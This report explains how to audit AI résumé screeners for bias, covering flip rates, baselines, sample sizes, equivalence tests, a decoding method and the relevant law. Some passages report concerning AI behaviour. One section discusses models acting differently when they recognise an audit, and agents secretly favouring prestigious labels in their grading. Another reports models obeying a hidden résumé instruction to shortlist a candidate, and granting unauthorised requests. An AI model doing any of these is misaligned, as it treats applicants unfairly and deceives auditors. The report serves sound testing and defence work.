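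### How a missing baseline misleads

A retest baseline shows how much of the flip rate is due to chance, but not how much is due to the model's sensitivity to any change in the text. Yang and colleagues showed how much it matters to measure this sensitivity by re-examining MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. MedPerturb had reported that models' treatment decisions were sensitive to the patient's gender and to the style of the description.

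Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a paraphrase as the comparison. For each altered description, they produced a harmless rewording that changed about the same share of the text. Matching the share was important because 6% of the answers to one question flipped when paraphrases changed 5% of the text, but 14% flipped when they changed 60%.

Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase. All five came from adding expressive language, such as exclamations, to the descriptions given to the smaller model, and none involved gender.

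Yang and colleagues also compared the alterations with a retest baseline (repeated runs of the unchanged text) in 24 combinations of alteration, question and model. In 14 of them, the alteration changed the answers more than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 effects did not hold up when compared with the paraphrase. An auditor who had only repeated the requests would have reported 14 effects, most of which may have been reactions to edited text in general.

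Gender may still have a small effect, which the experiment could easily miss with 100 descriptions and a strict correction for the number of tests. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too strict.

Comparing flip rates also ignores direction, so a name swap could flip no more verdicts than a paraphrase and still produce a group gap.

Yang and colleagues found a real gender effect that barely showed in how often the model's answers changed. They gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce the probability from 50% to 38% in an evenly balanced case. Most of the biographies were so clear that this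 shift didn't change the answer. In a pool with many close cases, the same shift would change far more answers.

Detecting such shifts directly requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. An employer can approximate them by asking for a score or by repeating each request and calculating the share of yes answers.

### How many applications to test

Suppose an auditor tests 300 independent pairs and finds no flips. The true flip rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ pairs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

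$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 300 pairs produces a changed verdict, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives a quick approximation of this limit. A flip rate of 1% would still mean about 100 changed verdicts among 10,000 applicants.

Detecting a small group gap takes many more pairs, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Let $\psi$ be the share of pairs that are discordant and $\delta$ the gap. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed to detect the gap 80% of the time is approximately

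$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose 5% of pairs are discordant, with 3% favouring one name and 2% favouring the other, a gap of 1 percentage point. The formula gives about 3,900 pairs, among which the auditor would expect roughly 117 flips in one direction and 78 in the other.

| Discordant pairs | Pairs needed for a 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 3-point gap |
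|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 430 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 | 1,300 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. Doubling the flip rate roughly doubles the number of pairs needed, so an erratic model takes more work to audit for bias. A small audit is therefore more likely to find "no significant gap" in an erratic model than in a steady one with the same bias.

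### Using the same résumés repeatedly

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Good test résumés are hard to write, so researchers often reuse a few of them under many names. Twelve résumés with 25 pairs of names each also make 300 pairs, but they are much weaker evidence. A borderline résumé may flip under many pairs of names, while an excellent one may never flip. In the extreme case, each résumé flips either every time or never, so the audit has only 12 independent observations. Finding no flips would then put an upper limit of 22% on the flip rate, instead of 1%.

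Most cases lie somewhere in between. If each résumé appears in $m$ pairs and the results for the same résumé have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of pairs is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If results from the same résumé have a correlation of just 0.1, the 300 pairs provide about as much information as 88 independent pairs, and finding no flips puts an upper bound of about 3% on the flip rate. Adding résumés is therefore better than adding names to the same résumés.

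Auditors who reuse résumés should calculate *clustered errors*, which treat all the versions of one résumé as a group. A common method is to draw whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculate the result, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Chen and Xiao did this with their 17 occupations as the groups. Qwen2.5-7B found the stronger candidate 55.5% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from 47% to 63%, so the model may have been no better than chance. They treat even these intervals as rough because 17 is a small number of groups.

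### Showing that a gap is small

A vendor may want to claim that its tool has no meaningful gap between groups. A non-significant result can't support that claim, because a small or noisy study will usually produce one even when a meaningful gap exists. In an equivalence test, the auditor assumes there is a meaningful gap unless the data rule it out. The auditor first sets the largest acceptable gap in either direction, and the data support the vendor's claim if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within those limits.

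The worked example at the start had 1,000 applications, with 60 discordant pairs favouring name A and 50 favouring name B. The 1-point gap was not significant, but its 90% interval runs from 0.7 points in favour of B to 2.7 points in favour of A. The employer therefore could not claim that the gap is below 1 point, or even below 2.

With 3,900 pairs, 5% of them discordant, the interval extends about 0.6 points on either side of the observed gap. An observed gap of 0.2 points would then support a claim that the true gap is below 1 point, while an observed gap of 0.5 points would narrowly fail to. With 300 pairs, the interval extends about 2.1 points each way, so even an observed gap of zero would not support that claim.

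The limit should reflect how a gap would affect people. If a company screens 50,000 members of a group, a gap of 1 percentage point affects 500 of them. A very large audit can find a statistically significant gap that is within the limit, which means the gap is real but small.

An equivalence test of the group gap doesn't bound the flip rate, so the auditor needs a separate upper bound on how far the flip rate exceeds the baseline.

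### Models that recognise an audit

All these calculations assume that a model treats test applications like real ones. A pair of applications that differ only in the names Emily and Lakisha is a familiar kind of test, and models' training data probably includes descriptions of many such experiments.

Evidence from gender-bias tests suggests that the wording of a test affects its results. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open-weight models descriptions of people's appearance, such as having long hair or a moustache, and measured which pronoun was most likely according to each model. Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, as many benchmarks do, and others did neither. Between matched prompts, roughly half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another, usually from "he" to "they". Mentioning gender had more effect than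 adding an instruction in most models, though not in Llama-3.1-8B. Similar edits to two published benchmarks changed their results substantially and sometimes reversed the direction of the bias.

Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models detected a test. Training text about gender bias probably uses more neutral pronouns than other text, so a model could reproduce that difference without detecting one. Some prompts also changed the task, since a request for "the gendered pronoun that comes to mind" differs from a request for "the word that comes to mind".

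Models split charity money equally when appeals differed only in the name, but not when the stories differed too. Lukk offers three explanations. The models may have detected an audit, learned how to respond to prompts that resemble bias benchmarks, or split the money equally because identical appeals deserve equal amounts. Equal splits were rare when appeals differed only in what had caused the person's need, so the models don't divide money equally whenever two texts are nearly the same.

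The larger racial gap with different stories ($121 compared with $36) is also weaker evidence of concealed bias than it seems. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out, and varied stories create more of them.

A model can also do well on familiar tests and badly on new ones. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Leakage* that many recent models no longer follow the misleading hints used in older honesty tests. In one of their new tests, coding agents graded answers that all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. All the agents gave higher scores when the label named a more capable model, and their reports mostly didn't mention the labels. The test didn't involve judging people, but the label worked much like a name on a résumé.

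Models' answers about whether they recognise a test are not very reliable. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models labelled 74% of comparisons with no demographic contrast as fairness tests when choosing from a list of purposes, but only 5% when answering in their own words.

It is safer to make the audit resemble ordinary work. An employer can take real applications, change one detail, and send them through the live system one at a time among the usual traffic, while keeping the results out of the hiring process. It can then compare these results with those from an obvious version of the same test. If the changed detail makes a larger difference in the disguised test, that test is the better guide to how the tool treats applicants. If the employer has access to the model's activations, measuring them may reveal associations even when the verdicts are equal, as Fuentes and Mueller argue.

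### What a formal guarantee covers

A mathematical guarantee would be more reassuring than a test if it covered the hiring decision. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, developed a method that comes with a guarantee and requires no retraining. It works while the model is writing, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. A program replaces sensitive words in the prompt, such as names, with a neutral marker.
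2. The model processes the original and the masked prompt in parallel, and the method blends its scores for each possible next token.
3. The method keeps only the tokens that have at least a minimum probability in both the blended and the masked version, and picks one of them.

With $z$ for the scores from the original prompt and $\tilde{z}$ for those from the masked one, the blend is

$$\hat{z} = (1-\lambda)z + \lambda\tilde{z}$$

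Suppose a model accepts an applicant with probability 0.8 under name A, 0.6 under name B and 0.7 with the name masked. Fayyazi and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$, the weight on the masked-name probability, to about 0.6. The blended probabilities are then 0.74 for name A and 0.66 for name B, so the gap between the names falls from 20 percentage points to 8.

The guarantee concerns the third step. Fayyazi and colleagues set the minimum probability using texts in which the next token is known. If $v^{*}$ is the true next token and $C$ the set of tokens the method keeps, then

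$$P(v^{*} \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, 10% in most of their experiments.

This guarantee holds under three assumptions. First, new prompts must be *exchangeable* with the calibration texts, which roughly means they come from the same source. Second, the masking must always make the same replacement and leave the structure of the text intact. Third, all versions must use the same vocabulary. An employer that calibrated the method on applications from nurses and then used it for engineers would violate the first assumption. Fayyazi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases, but it requires a limit on how much the new prompts differ from the calibration texts.

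Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only that the method rarely excludes the true next token, not that the model treats people equally. A method that excluded nothing would fully satisfy it. In the example, "yes" and "no" would both easily pass a minimum of 0.06, a value Fayyazi and colleagues use in an illustration, so the model could still accept the applicant under one name and reject them under the other.

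The guarantee also covers only one token at a time. For a response of $T$ tokens with an error rate of $\alpha$ per token, the simplest lower bound on the chance that every true token is in its set is $1 - T\alpha$. With an error rate of 10%, this bound reaches zero at ten tokens, which is less than one sentence of reasoning. Covering 100 tokens with 90% confidence would require an error rate of 0.1% per token, and the method would have to keep more tokens, including more that depend on the name. Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem covers single steps, and suggest calibrating on whole responses instead. But a hiring decision also depends on the cut-off, the other candidates and the human reviewer, which the calculation doesn't include.

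The guarantee also holds only on average across prompts, so it could fail more often for one group of applicants as long as it failed less often for others. When no token passes the minimum, which happened in fewer than 1% of steps, the method uses the most likely token in the blend, without any guarantee.

COFT reduced the gap between groups on a hiring benchmark by about a third, from 0.184 to 0.118 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.173 to 0.112 for Mistral-7B, both old models. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would remove the effect of the masked words, but an employer can get the same result by deleting the name before the model sees it.

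### An audit of readiness for deployment

The audit by Roy and colleagues combines more of these steps than most studies. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by removing required qualifications from basic résumés or adding preferred ones. Four open-weight models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) judged each résumé 20 times at temperature zero. The audit compared six forms of judgment: yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four.

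Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, while yes-or-no verdicts often didn't reflect them. MiniMax's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model shortlisted every version every time. Its verdicts were perfectly consistent because they didn't depend on qualifications that the job required. With the checklist, the models reliably detected added qualifications but were worse at detecting removed ones. MiniMax detected 26% of the removals and DeepSeek 87%.

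All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate was listed second, the opposite of the usual pattern in Rozado's experiment. For Nemotron and DeepSeek, the stronger candidate won less than half the time when listed first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was more likely to win in that order, but the models could also declare a tie, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the percentage.

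The same score meant different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no verdicts was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. An employer that changes models therefore has to set a new cut-off.

The test of names shows why an audit should report flips and gaps separately. Roy and colleagues added Indian first names and surnames to résumés, including some names associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects. They found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting. Yet GPT-OSS gave one weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is from the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Its cut-off was 73, so only the second version passed. In another case, Nemotron gave a résumé 78 points with the protected group's surname and 55 with the other surname.

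Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and thousands of comparisons will always include some extreme ones. Without an overall flip rate and a retest baseline for the named résumés, we can't tell how typical these examples are or whether the names caused them.

The audit also tested instructions that should not affect the verdict, such as a hidden line in a résumé telling the model to shortlist the candidate. Without protection, three of the four models often obeyed. Warning the model and marking the résumé's text as untrusted greatly reduced this for MiniMax and DeepSeek, and a warning alone stopped it in GPT-OSS. Nemotron still obeyed even when the text was marked. When staff without permission asked for an applicant to be shortlisted, the models complied 65% of the time if they had no rules on permissions, and about 1% of the time if they had such rules and the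 request was clearly marked.

Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of the whole system, including the prompt, the form of judgment and the permissions. A change to any of these requires a new audit. They don't set a score at which a system counts as ready, and their invented résumés can't show which candidates would do well in the job.

### What the law tests

None of the main legal regimes sets a maximum flip rate. They examine different things:

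| Rule | What it examines | Would it reveal a high flip rate? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity | No |
| Four-fifths rule (US) | Whether a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's | No |
| US fair-lending law | Whether a lender treats people differently because of a protected trait | Only if the flips depend on that trait |
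| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Possibly, but it sets no limit |

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most specific about audits. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city has needed an independent bias audit every year. It must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). The audit compares groups' selection rates, but the law doesn't require any particular result.

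In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city's own agency had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Illinois, by contrast, has since January 2026 prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe.

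The four-fifths rule is a screening test, not a definition of discrimination. Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain that if a tool falls below the threshold, the employer has to show that the tool's criteria relate to the job. Bommasani and colleagues examined positions one by one and found that pooling different jobs can also hide failures.

A name-swap test is relevant to US lending because the law still prohibits treating borrowers differently based on race or sex. Differences in approval rates alone now matter mainly for mortgages. Decisions that flip by chance or because of wording are outside these rules unless the flips affect one group more than another.

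The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring consistency. It classes recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk uses and requires such systems to be accurate and robust throughout their life. A provider could use a flip rate as evidence of this. But an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

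A tool can therefore pass a test of group rates while changing its verdict on a large share of applicants. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 applications to a screener under two names:

| | Yes under name B | No under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes under name A | 200 | 230 |
| No under name A | 170 | 400 |

The tool says yes to 43% of applicants under name A and 37% under name B, a ratio of 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 400 of the 1,000 applicants (40%) get a different verdict when the name changes. McNemar's statistic without the continuity correction is 60² / 400, or 9, well above the threshold of 3.84, so the difference in favour of name A is statistically significant. If the 400 changed verdicts had split evenly between the two names, the ratio would have been 1, but the flip rate would still have been 40%.

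Real models have come close to that rate. In *HALF* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters changed 37% of its résumé decisions when only demographic details changed, while Claude 4 changed 9.1%. The Llama model accepted about half of the résumés, and two unrelated decisions at that acceptance rate would disagree 50% of the time. Claude 4 accepted 26%, and unrelated decisions at that rate would disagree 38% of the time. The Llama model therefore changed its decisions about three quarters as often as it would have if it had decided each version independently, and Claude 4 about a quarter as often.

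An auditor can't calculate a flip rate from an employer's past decisions alone, because each person applied under one name and received one verdict. To calculate it, someone has to send altered versions of the applications through the tool.
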